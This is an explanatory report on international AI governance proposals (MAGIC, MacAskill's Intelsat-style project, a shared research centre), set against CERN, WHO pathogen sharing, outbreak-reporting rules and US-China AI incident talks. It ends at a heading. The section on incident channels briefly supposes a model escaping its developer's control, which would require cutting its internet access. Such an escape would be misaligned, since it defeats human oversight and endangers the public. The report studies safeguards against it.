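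MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as the strongest existing ones. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable models, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member states would fund the project and share what it produced, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Any country could join, but only a small, vetted group of scientists would do the most sensitive research.

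The philosopher William MacAskill set out a more commercial version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries created in the 1960s to own a satellite communications network. He and Rose Hadshar had argued in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that CERN was a poor guide, because people would probably use AGI mainly for business rather than science.

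The nine founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would buy shares, receive a return and agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Non-members that followed the same rule on training could buy access to the project's models and would also get a share of the profits. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

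His limit on outside training is 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Hausenloy and colleagues had expected to lower their limit over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. But frontier training runs have grown much larger since 2023. A treaty with a fixed number would soon have become either too strict or too loose, so its members would need a quick way to change the limit.

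### How they compare with CERN

None of the AI proposals meets all four of the conditions that helped CERN's founders.

| Condition | Shared research centre | Safety laboratory | Single developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expensive machine that is hard to divide | Partly, since academics can use computers at several sites | Only if it trains its own frontier models | Yes, though companies already pay for such machines |
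| Results with little immediate value | Only for some basic research | Partly, since customers also want safe AI | No |
| No private company far ahead | No | No | No |
| A host that members trust | Likely within Europe | Depends on the members | Hard to find if rivals join |

The missing conditions also matter more for some proposals than for others. A shared research centre can be useful even if companies have better models, because universities that need computing time for work on climate or proteins don't have to compete with OpenAI. A single developer has to be ahead of all other developers or persuade governments to stop them.

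### The cost of competing

CERN's members are contributing 1,232 million Swiss francs in 2026, or about $1.5 billion at an assumed rate of $1.25 per franc. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the same year, according to Tom's Hardware, which is roughly 470 times as much.

The two figures are only roughly comparable. Contributions to CERN pay mostly for running the laboratory, including salaries, electricity and maintenance, and leave out much of what universities spend on detectors. The companies' figure covers buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts several years. It leaves out their researchers' salaries but includes data centres that they rent to customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

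Comparing investment with investment is fairer. At $1.15 to the euro, the €16 billion first stage of CERN's proposed next collider would cost about as much as the four companies spend in nine days. The Centre for Future Generations' proposal includes €25 billion for data centres over three years. The companies spend that much in about two weeks, although the proposal's total annual budget would be around eight times CERN's. A government laboratory for frontier AI would have to spend far more than CERN to keep up with private firms.

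A single developer would cost even more. MacAskill estimates from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. He wants the joint project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it has enough of a lead to slow down when the work becomes dangerous. He admits that governments might find $1 trillion politically difficult, "let alone $10T", and wants them to start before the price rises that far.

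### Companies already have the people and the chips

All three proposals have to deal with the companies' lead in staff and hardware. The Centre for Future Generations proposes offering high salaries and research freedom to attract staff. It also argued in early 2025 that money might matter less, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model with relatively few resources. The companies' investment plans since then suggest that they still expect computing power to matter a great deal.

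Ho and colleagues' Collaborative and MacAskill's project would instead pay companies for access or development. This avoids building a new organisation from nothing, which was one of ITER's troubles. But a government that hires the leading developer needs enough experts of its own to judge the work, and may find it hard to change suppliers. MAGIC would remove the competition by law, so scientists could work on the most advanced systems only there. That works only if the governments of the countries where AI companies operate agree to shut down much of a very profitable industry.

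*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* treats the companies' lead as a reason not to build an international laboratory. It proposes leaving development to private companies under government rules and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. The paper argues that this would be more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Shareholders abroad would receive some of the profits, but unless the rules gave these shareholders more control over safety, they would have less than governments that jointly owned a project.

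### Results that are valuable at once

Unlike a discovery in particle physics, an AI model can earn money or help an army as soon as somebody runs it, so members of a joint project would argue over who could use it and on what terms.

A shared research centre could publish its basic research and still face a dispute over access to its best models. The Centre for Future Generations proposes three levels of access to try to settle this in advance. MacAskill relies on shares, which divide the profits but not the military advantage, and on a promise by the project's members not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. Other countries would have to trust that promise when the members had the most to gain by breaking it.

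Safety research also has commercial value. The Centre for Future Generations cites a Deloitte finding that organisations are 24% more likely to adopt AI if they consider its results reliable. A company that learned how to make its models reliable would therefore gain customers, and might not want a joint laboratory to share the method with its competitors.

A joint project might also speed up the development of dangerous systems. A shared research centre would openly aim to speed up AI development, since one of its purposes is to make Europe more competitive. A safety laboratory could do the same by accident if its methods also made models more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this risk at MAGIC and would check its research before sharing it, even with member countries. MacAskill accepts that his project would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to pause is worth it. That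 trade-off depends on the ban on outside training, because if a major country kept going, the project would have accelerated the race without gaining the power to stop it.

### Stolen models

A thief can copy an AI model's weights and run the model elsewhere, whereas a member that leaves CERN cannot take the collider with it. Theft would do little harm to a shared research centre that publishes its models. A safety laboratory that held companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target. The risk is greatest for a single international developer, because one theft could give an outsider the most powerful AI in the world.

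MAGIC would operate under extreme security. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, its scientists would work in separate groups under close monitoring, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that about 130,000 people can keep a secret.

The Manhattan Project's security record works against these proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, documents how Soviet spies penetrated the project and concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, rival teams would stay close behind. A joint AI project might be harder to protect than a national one because it would employ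 people from several countries, each with its own intelligence service.

MacAskill replies that governments might still protect a model better than private companies do. "If technically feasible", he would also divide the encrypted weights among the founding members, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. This would help protect the model in storage. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls that computer might be able to copy them unless its chips keep them secret.

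### Who controls a single developer

Only the proposals for a single developer risk concentrating too much power in one project. A research centre or a safety laboratory would leave other developers operating, so people who distrusted it could go elsewhere. If MAGIC or MacAskill's project worked as intended, there would be no other frontier developer. A single developer's mistakes would also be harder to correct. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

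MacAskill proposes the most detailed safeguards, but his voting rules may be weaker than they look. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders.

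Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes (67.5%), more than two-thirds. The only remaining check on it would be the founders' consent, which the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix does not require. A better rule would fix each country's share of the votes regardless of who bought the remaining shares.

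The plan would also put half of the computing power outside the United States and let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres. Members would forbid the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds internal auditors, a team that estimates risks separately from the people who manage them, and contingency plans for a seizure of power within the project. These measures might stop a small group from taking over, but they would be less useful against a host government willing to send soldiers into a data centre.

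How much this objection matters depends on the alternative. MacAskill thinks an international project would be safer than one run by the American government alone, because the partner countries would demand limits on American power. But he lists the concentration and abuse of power among the main disadvantages of an international project compared with well-regulated private companies.

### Could the United States and China both join?

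The European proposals are not designed to include both the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations would limit full membership to trusted allies and is concerned about technology reaching geopolitical competitors, which in practice excludes China. The United States is not among its proposed founders, and one of the centre's aims is to make Europe less dependent on American companies.

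Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together, and that Singapore might host it because it has good relations with both. But they explicitly leave aside whether the plan is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose their own bans, which could later become a treaty. In that case, American leaders would have to stop their own companies before knowing whether China would do the same.

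MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it. He leaves Taiwan out too, to make China more likely to join later. He thinks the United States would take part to share costs and secure its supply of chips, and that its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if it went ahead alone. He also tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI".

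Chinese leaders would have good reason to object to that. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. One work in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. According to the same work, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. MacAskill acknowledges that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict, but considers a UN-led project, which might include China, less feasible.

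A safety laboratory is the easiest of the three for both countries to join, because neither would have to give up its own developers. ITER shows that the two governments can belong to the same research project, although they have excluded AI from the science agreement between them. The laboratory could begin with models whose weights are already public, so neither country would have to hand over secrets. But its scientists would then have no access to either country's unreleased systems.

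## How health bodies share samples, warnings and vaccines

Scientists who want to study a dangerous AI model need access from the company that built it. Vaccine makers similarly often need virus samples from other countries, because the country that finds a new virus often cannot make a vaccine against it. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a network through which countries exchange influenza viruses, and it administers rules that require governments to warn each other of outbreaks. Both systems have broken down when a government expected to lose by sharing its viruses or information.

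### The influenza network

Influenza viruses change constantly, so last year's vaccine may protect poorly against this year's strains. The WHO has tracked the viruses since 1952 through a network that now has more than 150 laboratories in about 130 countries.

The work begins in clinics, where staff swab patients with flu symptoms. National influenza centres test the swabs and send a selection of viruses, including any unusual ones, to a collaborating centre. The seven collaborating centres are in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026). Scientists there read the viruses' genes and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still block the new viruses. They usually take the antibodies from ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. If the antibodies block the new viruses poorly,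 the vaccine probably needs a new strain.

Experts from the collaborating centres and regulatory laboratories recommend vaccine strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere, as the WHO's *Recommendations for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026-2027 northern hemisphere season* (2026) explains. They meet in February to choose strains for the northern winter because manufacturers need about six months to produce the vaccine. Laboratories in the network then supply companies with "candidate vaccine viruses", versions that grow well and are safe to handle in a factory.

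Rival states have good reasons to take part. A country that sends virus samples helps make its own vaccines match the strains its people will catch, and the WHO notes that being a collaborating centre helps an institution secure funding at home. The United States agreed to join the February 2026 meeting even though it had just left the WHO.

### Indonesia withholds its viruses

The exchange worked less well for countries that supplied viruses but could not buy the vaccines. H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Scientists feared it would start spreading easily between people. Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, so its samples were especially valuable.

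Late in 2006, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the WHO. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the WHO also acknowledged that some people had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that companies in rich countries got the viruses free and then sold products that the supplying countries could not afford.

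Indonesia sent almost no H5N1 samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous" but recognised that other developing countries supported Indonesia's position. Without the samples, scientists could not tell whether the virus was adapting to people or whether existing vaccine candidates still matched it. Indonesians would probably have been among the first victims if the virus had adapted.

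The complaint about vaccines was still valid. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. The WHO eventually distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but most arrived after the pandemic had peaked.

Indonesia's position became known as "viral sovereignty", the claim that a state has rights over viruses found on its territory and may set terms for access to them. It drew on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states rights over their genetic resources. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes how Brazilian access laws held up the sharing of Zika samples in 2016, until the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could collect it there. A government can therefore bargain over access to a virus only while few others have it, which is also when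 delays in sharing it are most dangerous.

### What the 2011 framework changed

After four years of talks, WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The framework is a resolution, so it does not bind governments as a treaty would. Much of its force comes from two standard contracts. Under one, laboratories in the network agree to share influenza viruses with pandemic potential and not to seek patents on the material they exchange.

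The other contract is between the WHO and an outside user, such as a vaccine company. A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. The options include donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving another 10% for the WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The percentages are negotiable, usually between 5% and 20%. The company makes these commitments before a pandemic, when it doesn't know how much the vaccine will be worth.

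Manufacturers that use the network also pay an annual contribution, according to the WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. The framework set the total at half the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year. Most of the money pays for preparation, such as laboratories and training, so a country benefits from taking part even if no pandemic occurs. The rest is for emergencies.

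By 2026 the WHO had collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and signed more than 100 contracts with outside users, according to the WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. It had secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, the WHO would get 440 million, or one dose for every 19 people in the world. That is far more than it could count on in 2009, but most people in poor countries would still have to wait for a vaccine.

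Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the PIP Framework the only working global system of its kind for public health. It has restored routine sharing of virus samples, but companies have not yet had to deliver the vaccine they promised to reserve, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. A contract with a company may also fail if the government of the country where the vaccine is made wants it first. In 2009 Australia made its manufacturer fill domestic orders before exporting doses to the United States.

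The contracts cover physical viruses, but it is unclear whether they cover the viruses' genetic sequences. A company that can design a vaccine from a sequence posted online may never need to sign a contract. In January 2020, companies began designing Covid-19 vaccines this way within days after the virus's sequence was published.

### The duty to warn

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, require governments to report outbreaks. An earlier version covered only a few named diseases, but governments rewrote it in 2005 after China concealed the early spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease.

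Four diseases always require notification, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

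The government must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. It may therefore have to report an unexplained cluster of severe pneumonia before anyone has identified the cause.

| What happens | What the government must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| National officials receive a report of an urgent event | Assess it | 48 hours |
| The assessment meets the test for notification | Notify the WHO | 24 hours after the assessment |
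| The WHO asks about a report from another source | Send at least a first reply | 24 hours |
| The government significantly restricts travel or trade beyond WHO advice | Explain its health reasons to the WHO | 48 hours |

The WHO may use news reports and other unofficial sources, so it can take up an outbreak that a government has not reported. But it cannot send inspectors without the government's consent. It can offer help, including a visit to the site, and if the government refuses, it can share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. The regulations set no penalty for late notification. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but gave the WHO no right to inspect.

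### Why governments delay

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The WHO learned of them from the announcement and media reports. It asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit had passed. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

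Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence by the first days of January, but the government had told them not to publish it without permission. A team in Shanghai published it on 11 January anyway, and officials closed its laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading from person to person. The government sealed off Wuhan three days later, after about five million people had left the city.

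Some of this delay came from uncertainty, because doctors had to identify the illness during flu season. But local officials also had reason to avoid bad news during the province's annual political meetings, and national officials wanted to control what the world learned. A faster warning might not have been enough. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, but an independent panel later called February a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen.

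On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced a heavily mutated coronavirus variant, later called Omicron, which researchers in Botswana had also found. South Africa had done what the regulations ask, but Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that day, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. The bans hurt tourism and made it harder for South African laboratories to get supplies for studying the variant. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before the announcement.

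The regulations allow governments to go beyond WHO advice if they have scientific reasons and restrict no more than necessary, but nobody can make them lift an unjustified ban. To a government considering a ban, delaying a dangerous virus by a few days may matter more than another country's lost tourism.

Suppose, for example, that a government finds a suspicious outbreak that has a 20% chance of being serious. Reporting it now would bring travel bans that do the country 5 units of harm. If the government stays silent and the outbreak is serious, the delay will do the country 20 units of harm through illness and lost output. The expected harm from silence is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than 5, so the government has reason to wait, even if a serious outbreak would do 200 units of harm to the rest of the world.

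Compensation of 2 for an early report would reduce the cost of reporting from 5 to 3, making it lower than the cost of silence, which is 4. Outside surveillance could also make reporting the better choice. If others had a 50% chance of discovering the outbreak and imposing the same bans, the expected cost of silence would rise to 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. The regulations help with detection by letting the WHO use unofficial sources, but they provide no compensation for a warning. Any system of alerts about AI would need to deal with the same incentive to stay silent.

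### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Covid-19 persuaded governments to negotiate a broader treaty. WHO members approved the Pandemic Agreement in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland among the countries that abstained. The United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, had already left the talks.

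The agreement extends the 2011 bargain beyond influenza. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests. The April 2025 negotiating text (WHO, 2025) specified that they would donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. But it did not define "participating manufacturer" or set the rules for access to viruses and data, which governments left to a later annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing.

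No state can sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect. The WHO resolution adopting the agreement (2025) called for the annex by the May 2026 assembly. Negotiators missed that date and asked for another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

Negotiators disagree most about what a company must promise before it gets access to a virus or its sequence. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that developing countries want standard, legally binding contracts, while the European Union opposes what its chief negotiator has called a "transactional approach". African countries propose a "federated model", in which countries or regions would keep the samples and data. A manufacturer would need both an access agreement with the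 country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

This would restore some of the bargaining power that suppliers lose when anyone can copy a sequence. It could also slow research in the first days of an outbreak, and it would fail if a country outside the system published the same data. According to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), Pakistan told negotiators in November that having data available somewhere is not the same as having traceable access to it under agreed rules. Pakistan argued that countries will share faster when they can see what they will get in return. Indonesia, now speaking for a group of developing countries, added that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

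Even basic terms remain undecided. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the Third World Network, delegates in September were still debating which pathogens have "pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part, and some delegations saw no reason to rush.

The ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. Its co-chair reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits, and negotiators scheduled three more sessions for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They still aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). For now, the 2011 framework covers only influenza, and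 there is no equivalent for a new coronavirus.

### How Americans and Soviets tested a polio vaccine

Cooperation between the Cold War superpowers produced two of the greatest successes in public health. In 1955, the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, an injection of killed virus. Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, was developing one from live but weakened virus. He grew the three types of poliovirus in monkey cells and selected strains that rarely caused paralysis when he injected them into monkeys' nervous systems.

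Children could swallow Sabin's vaccine, which made it cheap and easy to give. The weakened virus multiplied in the gut and produced immunity there, so vaccinated children were less likely to pass on polio. But Sabin needed to test it on a very large number of people, and millions of American children had already received Salk's vaccine.

The Soviet Union had growing polio epidemics and struggled to produce enough of Salk's vaccine. In January 1956, the Soviet virologists Mikhail Chumakov, Marina Voroshilova and Anatoly Smorodintsev visited American laboratories. Sabin travelled to the Soviet Union that June and later supplied his strains without charge. The main fear was that the weakened virus in his strains would regain its strength as it spread. Smorodintsev's team in Leningrad followed the virus as it passed from child to child and tested samples in monkeys for signs that it had become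 more dangerous.

Chumakov began mass vaccination in 1959, starting in the Baltic republics. About 15 million people in the Soviet Union received the vaccine that year, and more than 70 million had received it by the end of 1960. Polio cases fell sharply, but most of the campaign had no placebo group, and many Western scientists distrusted Soviet figures. The WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale virologist, to examine the work, and her favourable report helped persuade them. The United States licensed Sabin's strains in 1961 and 1962.

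Even a trial of this size could miss a rare danger. Later estimates put the risk of paralysis from the vaccine at about one case per 2.7 million doses. At that rate, 15 million single doses would cause five or six cases, which doctors could easily have mistaken for ordinary polio.

The collaboration gave Sabin a population in which to test his vaccine and gave Soviet scientists a vaccine they could manufacture themselves. The Soviet Union also gained prestige when it exported millions of doses to Japan during an epidemic in 1961. Neither government had to reveal military secrets, and each could check the results by counting cases in its own country.

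### Smallpox

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox at the WHO's 1958 assembly. The Soviet Union had recently returned to the organisation after several years' absence. It had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers could still bring it back across the country's long Asian border. In the winter of 1959–60, a man returning from India started an outbreak in Moscow, and the city vaccinated millions of people.

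The WHO adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 but gave it little money until 1967, when it began a larger campaign under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine over the whole effort. The dried vaccine could survive for a month at 37°C, whereas liquid vaccine soon spoiled in tropical heat. The United States paid for vaccination in 20 countries of western and central Africa and sent specialists from its Communicable Disease Center.

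At first, campaigners tried to vaccinate nearly everyone. If one patient infects five others on average in a population without immunity, vaccination must protect more than 1 − 1/5, or 80%, of people for an epidemic to shrink. That was hard in crowded or remote places. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine and used what he had around known cases instead. His teams found patients, isolated them and vaccinated people who might have met them.

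This method suited smallpox unusually well because patients had a visible rash and rarely infected others before it appeared, vaccination soon after exposure could still prevent illness, and no animal carried the virus. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Smallpox could spread again from any country that still had it, so both superpowers gained from spending money on eradication in poorer countries. The United States had no smallpox at home after 1949 but was still spending roughly $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks in the late 1960s. The whole campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million, which the United States would have recovered in two years by ending those measures. The two governments could also contribute separately. Soviet factories made vaccine and American specialists worked in Africa, while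 WHO staff coordinated the campaign and had independent laboratories test the vaccine.

### The weapons programme behind the cooperation

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons throughout these years, as did the United States until President Nixon ended its offensive programme in 1969. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but created no inspection system. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme. In the 1970s, Zhdanov chaired a scientific council that advised the programme.

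The same knowledge could be used to eradicate smallpox or to make it a weapon. Soviet military scientists produced smallpox virus as a weapon. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, they used a strain that a Soviet medical team had brought back from India in 1967. As countries stopped vaccinating after eradication, their people became more vulnerable to such a weapon.

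Health cooperation gave the United States little ability to discover Soviet work on biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but nobody could inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

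Vector, a Siberian laboratory that once worked on smallpox weapons, now hosts Russia's influenza collaborating centre. Vector and a laboratory in Atlanta are the only two places permitted to keep smallpox virus. WHO teams regularly inspect both for safety but have no power to search either country for undeclared stocks.

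## AI incident alerts and joint model testing between governments

A treaty requires governments to notify an international organisation of dangerous disease outbreaks by a set deadline. No worldwide arrangement of this kind exists for AI. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work. A separate group of governments, which does not include China, has tested AI models together since 2024.

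### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting led to no concrete cooperation. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the two sides' different expectations. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

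Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the next summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Both countries signed principles on emerging technologies there, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

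After Xi visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments issued nearly identical statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both said they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese statement called them the AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and China promised it "in" November.

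The White House did not say what would count as an incident. At talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

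Kratsios said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Earlier in September, a White House official had said that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The United States is therefore willing to exchange warnings with China but opposes the sort of international organisation that could receive warnings from everyone.

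On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, which the White House had announced more than six weeks earlier.

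### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But the account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation that might stifle AI.

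The American side made more specific claims the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

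Bessent gave two descriptions of the military agreement that differ in scope. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second description would not cover a drone choosing a single target, unless the governments counted that as major. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

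| Subject | What the United States announced | What China announced | What is known to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A Super Intelligence Dialogue, with an exchange by November | An AI Dialogue, with an exchange in November | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but no results of expert talks are public |
| Incident channel | A direct channel for serious incidents | A channel for AI incidents | No public sign that it is open |
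| Model testing | An expected exchange of best practices | General coordination on safety risks | No published exchange |
| Military AI | Human involvement, at least in major actions | AI always under human control | No joint text or monitoring |
| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails", without details | Greater cooperation on AI | Nothing specific |

The leaders' next chance to add substance is the G20 summit near Miami, which Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* dates to 14–15 December. They expect it to be their fourth meeting since May.

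### Keeping a channel in use

The United States and China already have crisis lines, but they have not always worked. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on an emergency line, and the Chinese military did not take the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites this as a warning for AI. He also notes that China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

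In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren think such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. But in 2022 China cancelled those meetings too, and they did not resume until 2024. Regular meetings may help governments resume talks after a crisis, even if they don't keep the talks going during it.

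Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes exchanging technical information routinely, so that officials know each other before an emergency. Reports would be voluntary and would cover shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by terrorists. The governments would deal with attacks they clearly attribute to each other outside the channel. This would keep accusations of spying out of it, but a government under attack may not know at first whether the other state ordered the attack. If an AI agent from a Chinese company entered an American power grid, American officials would need to ask Chinese officials about it before anyone had established who was responsible.

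Each government also needs someone who can respond to an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response. An official who receives a report that a model has escaped its developer's control needs to know whom to call at the company and who can order the company to cut the model's internet access.

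Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate 12 topics for a dialogue. The former officials thought only two, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software, had a better than even chance of success. Both groups considered cooperation valuable, but the participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the respondents largely through his own contacts, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general think. It does suggest that people who have negotiated with China expect less from a dialogue than people who study AI safety do.

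### A late warning to Australia

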